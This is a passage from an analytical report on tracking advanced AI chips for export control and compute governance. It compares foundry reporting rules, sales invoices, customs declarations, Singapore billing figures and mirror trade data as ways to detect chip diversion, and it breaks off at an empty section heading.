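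Checking Sophgo's stock against the dies it received might have exposed the scheme. A company that receives 2 million large dies should be able to account for a similar number in its products, warehouse and scrap, and TSMC could have made further deliveries conditional on seeing those records. Sophgo might have forged them, but inventing customers for hundreds of thousands of processors is harder than filling in one false order form. After the teardown, TSMC could also have used its archive, if it exists, to trace the ECID in Huawei's processor to a particular wafer and order.

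TSMC said in its April 2025 annual report that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products, according to Bloomberg's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025). This is fair in general, since a foundry can't follow a die through several resales, but it is a weaker excuse for a $500 million order from a direct customer. SemiAnalysis describes TSMC's checks on end customers as weak. Moolenaar's letter says that TSMC faces a potential penalty of $1 billion and has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

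### What foundries and packaging plants have to report

The US government responded in January 2025 with what the industry calls the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the rule's official text, explains why the earlier guidance had failed. Since 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the die in most AI chips. A customer could order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Foundries had trouble checking because contracts could prohibit them from analyzing a customer's design file, and it is difficult to judge performance from one.

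BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. It now presumes that any logic chip (one that processes data rather than storing it) is a restricted data center chip if the foundry made it with a 16/14-nanometer process or a more advanced one. The foundry or packaging plant needs a license to export such a chip anywhere in the world, unless it can use one of three routes:

- **Route A:** the chip's designer is on BIS's approved list, or counts as "authorized." Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries that BIS considers low-risk, have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agree to hand over vetting information.
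- **Route B:** the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and confirms that the transistor count is below a limit, normally 30 billion.
- **Route C:** a packaging plant on BIS's approved list confirms the transistor count.

The limit can be as high as 40 billion transistors, depending on the year and on whether the chip has high-bandwidth memory, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. BIS chose these criteria because a foundry can check them without relying on the customer's description of the chip's performance. The foundry always knows which process it used, and can learn the finished chip's transistor count from the packaging plant.

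The rule also created the nearest thing to an official production report. Every quarter, foundries must give BIS the names, model numbers (if known) and quantities of the products they have sold to each authorized designer. They attach a vetting form with questions about whether the designer is a legitimate company and whether it appears on US screening lists. The form also covers warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. The first reports were due on May 31, 2025.

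A registry could use these reports, but they omit most of what it would need. They cover sales to authorized designers but not to approved ones, and the initial list of 33 approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. Foundries don't have to report sales to the companies that design most of the world's AI chips. BIS reasoned that it needed more information about less familiar companies, which makes sense for catching another company like Sophgo but not for counting H100s. Foundries also have to report only the quantities they sell, so BIS can't calculate a balance without separate figures for output, scrap and stock. The 24 packaging companies that BIS initially approved can vouch for transistor counts, but only foundries have to file quarterly reports.

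In principle, BIS could close part of this gap without new legislation. The rule allows it to impose reporting requirements on approved designers and packaging companies that raise national security or foreign policy concerns. A quarterly report with one line per chip model, listing good dies, finished chips, scrap and stock, would be enough for the basic balance. TSMC alone could supply much of this for the chips it both makes and packages, since it is also on the approved packaging list.

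For more than a year it was unclear whether the rule still applied in full. The license requirement behind it first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls that BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. In the August 2026 letter, Moolenaar warned that foundries might conclude they could export unpackaged dies without the checks. He wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and the other foundries had followed the rule, and he asked BIS to confirm that the rule was still in force.

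### The November 2026 rule

In June 2026, two US senators, one from each party, asked the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, partly meets that request. Much of it concerns data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the presumption about advanced chips and gives foundries and packaging plants fewer ways around it.

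The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that Routes B and C no longer apply if the chip's designer, or its ultimate parent company, is based in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can use only Route A. Under the 2025 criteria, a company with a Chinese parent can't get onto the approved list, so the foundry would have to apply for a license. The change is meant to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in Southeast Asia that order chips with transistor counts kept just below the limit.

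The new rule would have caught Sophgo at the first step, because the company was openly Chinese. A front that hid its owners would be harder to catch. The foundry now has to establish who ultimately controls the designer, and it can check company registers and bank records before making anything. Those checks are probably more reliable than a customer's account of what a die is for, but they can fail if the real owner uses a nominee.

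The rule also affects many chips unrelated to AI. The 16- and 14-nanometer processes are about a decade old, and Chinese companies use them for phones, televisions and cars. TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, who now have to prove that their chips comply, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026). The details may still change because BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). For designers that want a place on the approved list, BIS (2026) moved the application deadline in April to December 31, 2026, after which applicants can count as authorized for only 180 days.

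## Sales invoices and server makers' shipping records

The production balance subtracts the chips a vendor has shipped, a number an auditor gets from the vendor's sales files. After the first sale, the best evidence of a chip's location is usually in the files of the companies that bought and resold it. Companies keep these files to get paid and to settle delivery complaints, so they tend to record prices carefully but serial numbers only when somebody needs them.

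### What the documents contain

A sale of AI servers normally produces at least five documents. Companies design their own forms, but most contain roughly the following:

| Document | Who writes it | Main fields | Serial numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer | Order number, product code, quantity, price, billing and delivery addresses, requested date | No, because the seller hasn't picked the units yet |
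| Invoice | Seller | Invoice and order numbers, billing address, product code, quantity, price, tax, payment terms | Rarely |
| Packing list | Seller's warehouse | Order number, delivery address, contents and weight of each box | Often, for expensive equipment |
| Electronic shipping notice | Seller's software | Shipment and order numbers, carrier, delivery address, expected arrival, contents of each box | Optional |
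| Warranty registration | Customer, reseller or manufacturer | Serial number, model, start date, owner's name and address | Yes |

An invoice for 800 H100 modules shows how many the buyer has to pay for but doesn't identify the individual modules. An auditor can check the invoice total against the payment on a bank statement. Exporters tend to copy the quantity and value from the invoice into the export filing, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is correct.

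The shipping notice is a data file that the seller sends before the delivery arrives, so that the buyer's warehouse staff can scan the boxes against it. The common formats have a place for serial numbers, but the two companies decide whether to use it. Requiring serial numbers in the notices for AI chips would probably be one of the cheapest improvements, since the software already exists. The buyer's scan on arrival would also give the auditor a second list, made by a company that doesn't want to pay for missing goods.

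Of the five records, only a warranty registration both requires a serial number and might name the final owner. But manufacturers often start the warranty automatically when they ship the machine, so the registration names the first buyer unless a later owner asks for a correction.

### Following one module through three sales

Suppose Nvidia sells 800 modules to a server maker, which puts eight in each of 100 servers. A distributor buys all 100 servers and resells 60 to cloud company A and 40 to cloud company B.

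| Sale | Invoice lists | Shipping record lists | What an auditor needs to find one module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to server maker | 800 modules | 800 module serials | Nvidia's shipping file |
| Server maker to distributor | 100 servers | 100 server serials | The server maker's parent–child table |
| Distributor to A and B | 60 servers and 40 servers | Possibly only quantities | The distributor's scan of each outgoing server, if there was one |

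The paperwork for the second sale doesn't list the module serial, because the server maker is selling servers rather than individual modules. An auditor can usually find the serial in the server maker's assembly records.

The more serious break in the records comes at the distributor. If its staff record only a product code and a quantity when they ship from a stock of 100 identical servers, nobody can tell later which servers went to A and which to B. If ten of them turn up in China, the records trace them only as far as the distributor. Counting might still help. If A can show an auditor all 60 of the servers it bought but B can show only 30 of its 40, B would have to account for the other ten. But if B has replaced them with similar servers bought elsewhere, the auditor would also have to read the serial numbers.

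Distributors matter because chip companies sell so much through intermediaries. According to Gupta (2026), *Bad Data Is the Biggest Export Compliance Risk Chip Makers Face*, more than 70% of high-tech transactions pass through distributors and resellers. Gupta works for Model N, which sells software for managing this kind of data, and so has an interest in making the problem sound serious, but the article's description of the process is still useful. Manufacturers learn about later sales mainly from reports that distributors send them, including claims for discounts. In one common arrangement, called ship-and-debit, a distributor sells to a particular customer at a reduced price that the manufacturer has approved, then claims the difference back. This gives distributors a reason to report who bought the goods, but it also gives dishonest ones a reason to name whichever customer qualifies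 for the biggest discount.

Nvidia's annual report for fiscal year 2025, which ended on January 26, 2025, distinguishes direct customers, such as server makers and distributors, from indirect customers, such as cloud companies, that buy through them. A year later Nvidia added cloud companies and AI developers to its examples of direct customers, which suggests some large sales go through fewer intermediaries. Two direct customers, which Nvidia doesn't name, accounted for 36% of revenue in fiscal 2026, or about $78 billion. If they are server makers, their assembly records alone would cover a large part of Nvidia's sales.

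Nvidia's knowledge of its indirect customers seems less exact. In *Segment Information*, a note to the accounts that it filed in February 2026, Nvidia estimates that 76% of data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia would presumably not need to estimate this if it had matched every server to its final buyer, although it may have better records than it uses for its accounts.

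*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that resellers report their transfers to a registry, as CNAS also recommended. This would make the servers traceable again only if the reports included serial numbers, since a report of "60 servers to A", like the invoice, would not identify which servers were transferred.

### Why honest invoices and shipments disagree

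An invoice and a shipping record can list different places for innocent reasons. A multinational company may have its invoices sent to one regional office, for tax reasons or to keep all its purchasing in one team, while the servers go to data centers in other countries. In a drop shipment, the seller invoices the reseller but sends the goods straight to the reseller's customer. Some Nvidia customers also buy chips directly and hire another company to build them into servers, so the invoice may go to the customer and the chips to the builder.

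Other differences are about number. Under a consignment arrangement, the vendor keeps stock at a server maker's factory and sends an invoice only when the server maker uses a chip. Returns also complicate the count, because the vendor issues a credit note, a document that cancels all or part of an earlier invoice. Suppose a vendor's invoices for a quarter, minus credit notes, cover 10,000 chips, while its warehouse shipped 10,545:

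| Step | Chips | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invoices minus credit notes | | 10,000 |
| Add chips sent to consignment stock and not yet used | +600 | 10,600 |
| Subtract chips used from consignment stock that left in an earlier quarter | −250 | 10,350 |
| Add chips shipped in the last days of the quarter and invoiced in the next | +180 | 10,530 |
| Subtract chips shipped late last quarter and invoiced in this one | −140 | 10,390 |
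| Add free replacements under warranty | +60 | 10,450 |
| Add back returned chips that credit notes removed from the invoice total | +90 | 10,540 |

The vendor has five chips left to explain out of an initial difference of 545. An auditor would need a document for every line, because a vendor could list missing chips as "consignment stock". The 600 consigned chips should be at the server maker's factory, where someone can count them.

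A credit note can also mislead an auditor who looks only at dollar amounts. If chips sell for $40,000 each, a $400,000 credit could mean that the customer returned ten chips, or that the vendor cut the price of 1,000 chips by $400 each and no chips were returned.

Nvidia recorded $178 million in returns for credit in fiscal 2025, only 0.14% of its revenue. That figure covers all of its products, but it equals the value of about 4,450 AI chips at $40,000 each. A diverter could hide many chips behind false returns if nobody checked that the chips had arrived back at the warehouse.

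Timing can produce far larger differences. Nvidia's data center computing products brought in $162.4 billion in fiscal 2026, an average of about $3.1 billion a week. At the same price per chip, two accurate sets of records whose quarters end a week apart could differ by roughly 78,000 chips. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so its annual figures never cover exactly the same period as a customer's calendar-year accounts. Comparing individual shipments avoids this problem, because a shipment missing from one quarter should appear in the next.

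### The Singapore billing gap

According to its fiscal 2025 annual report, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion that year, or 18% of its revenue, to customers in Singapore. Shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue, or under $2.6 billion, so Nvidia billed at least $21 billion more there than it shipped there. Billings to Singapore had grown about tenfold in two years, while total revenue had grown less than fivefold.

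These figures attracted suspicion, partly because of Singapore's business ties with China. TrendForce cited Tom's Hardware's point that many Chinese technology companies have offices in Singapore. It also reported an innocent explanation, that global companies commonly bill through a regional hub without sending the goods there. Nvidia likewise says in its report that customers use Singapore "to centralize invoicing" and that the products almost always go elsewhere.

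The gap between the number of chips Nvidia bills to Singapore and the number it ships there is a poor measure of smuggling. Treating the whole gap as smuggling would give more than 500,000 missing chips from a single year, assuming a price of $40,000 each. But if an American cloud company's purchasing office in Singapore orders 10,000 chips for data centers in Japan and Ohio, Nvidia bills all 10,000 to Singapore and ships none there. This adds 10,000 chips to the gap, even though they all went where they were supposed to go. A smuggler could produce the same gap by having the invoice sent to Singapore and the servers sent to a warehouse in a third country. If the smuggler instead had the servers delivered to Singapore and then sent them on to China, they would add nothing to the gap.

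Some of the money is also unrelated to AI chips. Wccftech points out that the Singapore figure includes gaming products and that several makers of gaming cards operate in the region.

In the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia's Singapore billings rose 80% from a year earlier to $10.1 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that, by Nvidia's account, 99% of the "controlled data center compute revenue" in that total came from customers based in the United States. This makes it much less likely that Chinese companies with Singapore offices were openly buying controlled chips on a large scale. The remaining 1% could still be worth up to $101 million, or about 2,500 chips in one quarter. A customer's home country also doesn't show where the chips went. An American reseller, or an American cloud company with data centers in Southeast Asia, could pass them on to someone else.

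To investigate the gap, an auditor would need the delivery country, final user and serial numbers for each Singapore invoice. Nvidia must already have the delivery countries, because it calculated that shipments to Singapore were under 2%. Publishing Singapore billings by delivery country would take little effort and explain much of the gap, though some customers might object.

Nvidia has instead stopped publishing the Singapore figure. Since the third quarter of fiscal 2026, it has divided its revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, which it considers a better picture of its business. It also recalculated the earlier years, so it is possible to compare the two methods for fiscal 2025:

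| Location | By billing address ($ billion) | By headquarters ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | Not listed separately |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 |

The American total rises by $16.2 billion, which fits the explanation that American companies were buying through foreign offices. The Chinese total rises by $7.9 billion, so companies headquartered in China must have been billed for at least that much outside China. The billing figures had therefore understated Chinese companies' purchases by almost a third. This doesn't show that the companies broke any rules, because the total includes gaming products and chips like the H20, a weaker model that Nvidia could sell in China without a license at the time.

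Neither column shows where the chips are. Nvidia warns in both reports that products may go somewhere other than the listed location, and the newer table no longer comes with a shipping figure for Singapore. The change probably makes the data slightly less useful for checking a registry.

### Chips sold before the registry begins

A registry needs to start with an inventory of existing chips, or smugglers can pass off unlisted chips as old ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, wrote that millions of AI chips already existed and that they knew of no central effort to track them. Nvidia's data center computing products brought in about $315 billion over the four fiscal years to January 2026. At $40,000 per chip, that would be nearly 8 million chips, but this is only a rough estimate because the revenue covers a mix of products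 and prices.

Engineers can't add location checks to many existing chips, and this gap will last as long as the chips remain useful (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). Old sales records are therefore one of the few ways to find these chips without searching every building.

The most detailed plan for using such records comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training, and any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. To find the existing chips, governments would do the following:

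1. Require owners to declare every group of chips above the limit.
2. Collect the past few years' sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, from distributors, and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo.
3. Compare the buyers in those records with the owners' declarations.
4. Send inspectors to places that seem to have undeclared chips.

Inspectors from other countries could check samples of the sales data, so companies would not have to show them all of it. Authorities would start with the largest sites, aiming to monitor those with the computing power of more than 10,000 H100 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest groups would take two years.

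Suppose sales records show that buyers in one country received 50,000 H100s. Owners declare 44,000, and other records show that 2,500 were scrapped and 1,800 were sold abroad, which leaves 1,700 unaccounted for. These could be in 106 university labs and small companies with 16 chips each, in which case nobody had to declare them, or they could all be in one secret data center. By the treaty's figures, 1,700 H100s could reach the treaty's upper limit on a training run in about a week. The sales records would show where the chips went only if they named the final buyers.

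Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful to a country's own authorities for finding groups of 1,000 chips or more, but only somewhat useful for groups of 100 or 16. This is plausible because small buyers are more likely to have bought from a reseller, where the record of serial numbers tends to end. Yet they rate the same records as very useful to foreign inspectors even for groups of 16, although those inspectors might see only samples. They argue that even classified government projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This is a good argument for a project with 10,000 chips, but it is much less convincing for one with 16.

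In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (flexHEGs), Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a similar "census" of older AI chips, based on chip makers' records and any government registries that exist at the time. A flexHEG is a secure processor attached to an AI chip that can prove what the chip has been doing or prevent certain uses. Older chips would lack one, but after the census some could be sent back to have one fitted. Aarne and Petrie expect the census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own most of the chips, house them in a limited number of large data centers, and have to keep records under export controls.

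The last of these reasons is weaker for older chips. US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years, so by December 2026 an exporter may have legally discarded its records of A100s shipped before December 2021. A government that might want a census later could order companies now to preserve these records. This would cost very little and wouldn't require deciding how the registry should be designed.

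Aarne and Petrie concede that a census probably could not be perfect or prove that no government has a secret data center, partly because governments may be able to make companies under their jurisdiction falsify records. They still think it could reduce unaccounted-for computing power to an amount comparable to other marginal sources, such as gaming chips.

A government can falsify records more easily when the companies that keep them are in its own country. If China ordered a Chinese cloud company to hide 20,000 Nvidia chips, Nvidia's sales files in the United States might still show the original purchase. Hiding the same number of Huawei chips would be easier, because the designer, the buyer and, for chips made in China, the foundry would all be Chinese. The United States would have a similar advantage in hiding Nvidia chips from Chinese inspectors, because Nvidia and its largest cloud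 customers are American. However, TSMC in Taiwan would have its own count of the dies.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors compare registry entries with factory output logs, customs and shipping documents, and purchase data from large cloud companies. To hide chips, a government would then have to alter several sets of records consistently, including some in other countries. This is much harder than changing one company's invoices, but the protection is weakest for chips that never crossed a border.

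## Export filings, import declarations and trade statistics

When AI chips cross a border, the exporter files a declaration with one government and the importer files one with another. Lying on either is usually a crime, and a smuggler who falsifies one may have no control over the other. This makes customs records a useful check on a vendor's files, even though exporters copy much of the information from their own invoices. The main weakness of customs forms is that governments designed them to collect duties and compile statistics, which don't require identifying individual chips.

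### What the two forms contain

A company that exports goods from the United States files a declaration through a government database called the Automated Export System. The Census Bureau's regulations list the declaration's fields in 15 CFR 30.6. Import declarations vary from country to country, but most contain roughly the same information as the American export declaration.

| Subject | US export filing | Typical import declaration |
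|---|---|---|
| Companies | Exporter, ultimate consignee, any agent or intermediate consignee | Importer, consignee, foreign seller or manufacturer |
| Places | Port of export, country of ultimate destination | Country of origin, country of export, port of arrival |
| Transport | Export date, carrier, shipment reference | Arrival date, carrier, carrier's reference number |
| Goods | Tariff code, description, quantity, weight, value | Tariff code, description, quantity, weight, value, duty |
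| Permission | License number or exemption, export-control code | Import permit, if the country requires one |
| Individual units | Vehicle identification number, for used vehicles only | Usually nothing |

Neither the US export filing nor the import declaration requires serial numbers for AI chips. Exporters have to identify each used vehicle individually, because the US government wants to catch stolen ones, but for a shipment of 800 H100 modules worth $32 million they only have to give the quantity. Adding a similar field for AI chips would probably be the simplest way to get serial numbers for direct US exports. Exporters often already have the numbers on their packing lists.

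The consignee field also may not show who ends up with the chips, because the "ultimate consignee" is the party abroad that receives the shipment, which may be a distributor. The form has a code for resellers, so an auditor can at least see which shipments are likely to be resold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tells exporters to be suspicious if this field names a freight company, mail center or bank that has no obvious need for large numbers of AI chips. It also recommends asking customers where they will install the chips, which is closer to what a registry needs, but its list of recommended customer information doesn't include serial numbers either.

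Exporters file before the goods leave, generally at least two hours before departure for air cargo and 24 hours before loading for ships, so the filing describes the planned shipment. Exporters have to correct errors that they learn about later, but a freight company that changes the destination on purpose is unlikely to tell the exporter.

The largest gap in US export filings is that they cover only goods leaving the United States. A server maker in Taiwan can put Nvidia chips into servers and ship the servers straight to Malaysia. US export controls still apply to those chips, but no one files a US export declaration for them. Taiwan's customs service has the export record, and the US government would have to ask for it.

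Federal law generally keeps individual US export filings confidential, although enforcement agencies can use them. Outside researchers get only monthly totals for each tariff code and partner country.

### Serial numbers in reports to BIS

BIS can require separate reports on top of the export filing, and some of them already ask for serial numbers. The table shows four of the reports in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743*, as the rules stood in December 2025:

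| Exports covered | Deadline | What the report identifies |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance computers sent to certain countries | End of the month after the export | Model and serial numbers |
| More than 100 thermal imaging cameras sent to certain countries without an individual license | Twice a year | Model numbers, and serial numbers for cameras that have them |
| Sensitive items shipped under certain license exceptions | Twice a year | Export-control code, number of units and country |
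| Advanced chips that a foundry makes for an "authorized" designer | Every quarter | Model, if known, and quantity |

The computer report contains most of what Grunewald and Aird wanted from a chip registry, including the end user's name and address. It also gives the carrier's reference number for the shipment, which an auditor could use to find the matching import declaration. The report seems to come from the 1990s requirement that Grunewald and Aird used as a precedent, so the requirement has narrowed but hasn't lapsed.

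Some AI servers may already fall under this rule. It applies to computers above a certain performance level, which BIS measures using arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, the kind that scientific simulations need. AI mostly uses shorter numbers, but a server with eight H100s would probably exceed the limit anyway. China is one of the countries covered, so BIS may already be entitled to serial numbers for H200 servers that companies sell there under license. These would probably be server serials, so an auditor would need the server maker's parent–child table to match them to chips.

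Exporters have to send the computer reports to Washington by courier, and someone would have to enter the numbers into a database before comparing them with other records. The camera reports go by email and are a better model for AI chips. They show that BIS can require serial numbers even for exports that don't need an individual license.

### Tariff codes and export-control codes

Customs officers classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of six-digit codes that almost all trading countries share. Countries can add digits of their own after the sixth. The codes describe what kind of object something is and say little about how powerful it is. One AI chip may pass through several of them on its way to a data center:

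| Form of the chip | Likely code | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged chip | 8542.31 | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |
| Module or graphics card | 8473.30, sometimes 8471.80 | Other computer parts and add-on units |
| Server | 8471.50 | Ordinary servers and other processing units |
| Complete system of several machines | 8471.49 | Other computer systems |

AI servers share a customs code with ordinary servers because both are classed as data-processing machines. Customs services usually charge the same duty on both, so they've had little reason to separate them.

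Analysts often try to find AI servers by dividing the total value by the number of machines. This works if a shipment contains only AI servers. But if a country imports 100 AI servers at $300,000 each and 900 ordinary servers at $10,000 each, the average is $39,000. That is a plausible price for a fairly good ordinary server, even though more than three-quarters of the money went on AI servers.

The changing codes also make it easy to count a chip more than once. Taiwan might export a module to a server factory in Mexico, which exports the finished server to the United States, and a cloud company might then send that server on to Brazil. The chip would appear in three countries' export figures, once as a computer part and twice inside a server, so adding up world exports would overcount chips.

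Export-control codes solve part of this problem. The United States gives sensitive goods an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which does depend on performance. The most powerful AI chips are classified as 3A090.a, and computers containing them as 4A090.a. If such a computer falls under another category, for instance because of its encryption features, its code ends in ".z", as in 5A992.z. Exporters generally have to put the ECCN in the filing, so BIS can pick out AI chips in the confidential records even though the public totals mix them with other goods. BIS would have to search for all of these codes, because 3A090 alone would miss most servers.

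The tariff code is often the only classification that appears on both the American export filing and the foreign import declaration. An importer in another country has no reason to enter an American Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) unless its own government uses the same code. The American filing might list a shipment as "5A992.z, 100 servers", while the import declaration lists the same 100 servers under tariff code 8471.50, which also covers thousands of other servers.

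US import records have separated some AI chips from other goods since January 2026, when President Trump imposed a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI308. Chips going into US data centers and several other uses are exempt. The order defined the group by computing performance and memory speed, and importers declare such duties with an extra code next to the ordinary one. This shows that governments can distinguish AI chips on customs forms when they have a financial reason to do so. But the duty applies only to imports into the United States, and the chips that BIS is concerned about are mostly going elsewhere. The six-digit codes that countries share will continue to group AI servers with ordinary ones until the next edition of the Harmonized System takes effect in 2028.

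### New licenses for five countries

A new BIS license requirement creates records for some of the most likely smuggling routes. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. The requirement also covers shipments from third countries and transfers within the five countries. The same rule narrowed the foundries' options for exporting advanced chips.

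A license application lists the buyer, the end user and the quantity before any chips ship. An auditor could compare the number of chips BIS approved with the numbers the exporter and importer declared. If BIS approved 5,000 chips for a data center in Malaysia and export filings show 6,000, someone has probably broken the terms of the license. If the filings show 4,000, the remaining 1,000 may not have shipped yet.

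The rule requires no license for chips going to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in the United States, but this exception is subject to what BIS's summary calls "certain reporting requirements." American cloud companies are among the largest buyers of AI chips, so the reports could cover more chips than the licenses do.

According to Morrison Foerster, the duty to report falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. It therefore extends to companies outside the United States. A Taiwanese server maker that ships to an American company's data center in Johor, Malaysia, files no US export declaration, but it would have to report the shipment in order to use the exception.

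The reports' usefulness for reconciliation depends mostly on whether they identify individual chips. If they give only models and quantities, as the foundry reports do, BIS can check only totals. If they list serial numbers, as the thermal camera reports do, BIS will have the beginnings of a registry for chips that American companies hold in five countries, though it would still need updates when chips moved or broke.

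The rule also restricts how data centers anywhere in the world use the chips. A company needs a license to supply a data center if it knows the data center will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The computing power of several data centers is added together if they are networked to work as one.

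Customs records can't show whether a data center has crossed this limit. Its owner could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company in March and another 100 in April without moving any chips. The owner would need a license for the change, but no one would file an export or import declaration. An auditor would have to look at rental contracts and usage records instead.

The transition will also produce some false alarms. Morrison Foerster describes a 30-day grace period for certain shipments already on their way on November 19, so a server could legally arrive in Singapore in December without a license. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

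Compliance delays may also make trade figures for the end of 2026 look unusual. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) cites sources who told the Financial Times that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. If exports to these countries drop in December and jump in the spring, the most likely cause is a paperwork backlog.

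On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance to close a possible loophole, open for about a year, for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* reports that it was unclear how many chips had been exported that way. Export filings alone probably couldn't provide the number. They give the consignee's name and country, but a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia appears in them as a Malaysian company. To count the chips, someone would also have to look up each consignee's owners and find the shipments that started outside the United States.

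### Malaysia's permits

In July 2025 Malaysia added its own record when its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export powerful American AI chips or move them through the country. Companies must also give at least 30 days' notice and report suspected illegal activity. AI Apps' *Malaysia limits data center expansion* describes the permit requirement as a response to US pressure and to reports that chips were being diverted to China.

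Malaysia's permits should be particularly useful for goods in transit. A crate that arrives at a Malaysian port and leaves on another ship may not be counted in Malaysia's import figures, so a permit could be the only Malaysian document that identifies the contents as AI chips. Comparing the permits with US licenses would also show whether the two governments had approved the same shipments.

Malaysia's permit system provides little information about chips that stay in the country, where many go into new data centers. Smugglers are also unlikely to apply for permits, and a missing permit becomes evidence only after someone finds the chips elsewhere and proves that they passed through Malaysia.

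Governments have reasons to cooperate. Baker Botts' *U.S. AI Chip Policy* interprets the tighter rules in Malaysia and India as an effort to look like reliable partners to the United States, since both countries need imported chips for their AI plans. In the November rule, BIS also says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tougher licensing. This could encourage better record-keeping, but it might also make governments reluctant to publish detailed trade data that could embarrass them.

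### How mirror data works

Mirror data is one country's recorded exports set beside the partner country's recorded imports of the same goods. The two numbers should in principle match but rarely do, and most of the work is finding out why.

Suppose country A reports that it exported 1,600 AI servers to country B in one quarter, at $250,000 each. Country B reports importing only 1,310 servers from A. An analyst could work through the difference as follows, using made-up figures:

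| Step | Servers | Running total | Value ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exports that A reported | | 1,600 | 400.00 |
| Add 2% for freight and insurance | | 1,600 | 408.00 |
| Subtract servers that left A late in the quarter and arrived in the next one | −100 | 1,500 | 382.50 |
| Add servers that left A last quarter and arrived in this one | +60 | 1,560 | 397.80 |
| Subtract servers that only passed through B on the way to a third country | −50 | 1,510 | 385.05 |
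| Add servers made in A that reached B through a third country | +30 | 1,540 | 392.70 |
| Subtract servers in B's free zones | −120 | 1,420 | 362.10 |
| Subtract servers that importers in B declared as computer parts | −80 | 1,340 | 341.70 |
| Imports that B reported | | 1,310 | 334.05 |
| **Unexplained difference** | | **30** | **7.65** |

Countries usually value exports at the point of departure and imports at the point of arrival, so import values include freight and insurance. The International Monetary Fund's standard allowance for these costs is 6%, which is too much for goods as expensive for their weight as AI servers. Using 6% instead of 2% would add $16 million to the expected imports, the equivalent of about 63 servers. Freight and insurance don't affect the number of servers, which is one reason to compare quantities where possible.

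Comparing two countries' trade records also requires adjusting for timing and route. If a crate leaves on March 30 and arrives on April 4, the two countries record it in different quarters. Exporters report the last destination they know of, while importers usually report the country where the goods were made. If a company in country A sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, which resells it in country B, then A records an export to Singapore and B may record an import from A.

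Free zones are areas where companies can store or process goods without paying import duty. Some countries include goods in these zones in their trade figures, and others count them only when they leave the zone for the domestic market. Misclassification can be an honest mistake, since a half-assembled server is hard to tell apart from a set of parts.

Thirty servers are still unexplained, or 240 chips if each server contains eight. The servers may have been stolen in transit, or a clerk may have typed 1,310 instead of 1,340.

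The example also shows how an analyst can mistake a diversion for a harmless discrepancy. The 50 servers that passed through B went to a third country, and if that country was China, they are the diversion the investigation was looking for. The 120 servers in the free zones may have left again without appearing in B's ordinary trade figures. An auditor should find out where each shipment went before subtracting it.

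### Using mirror data to find evasion

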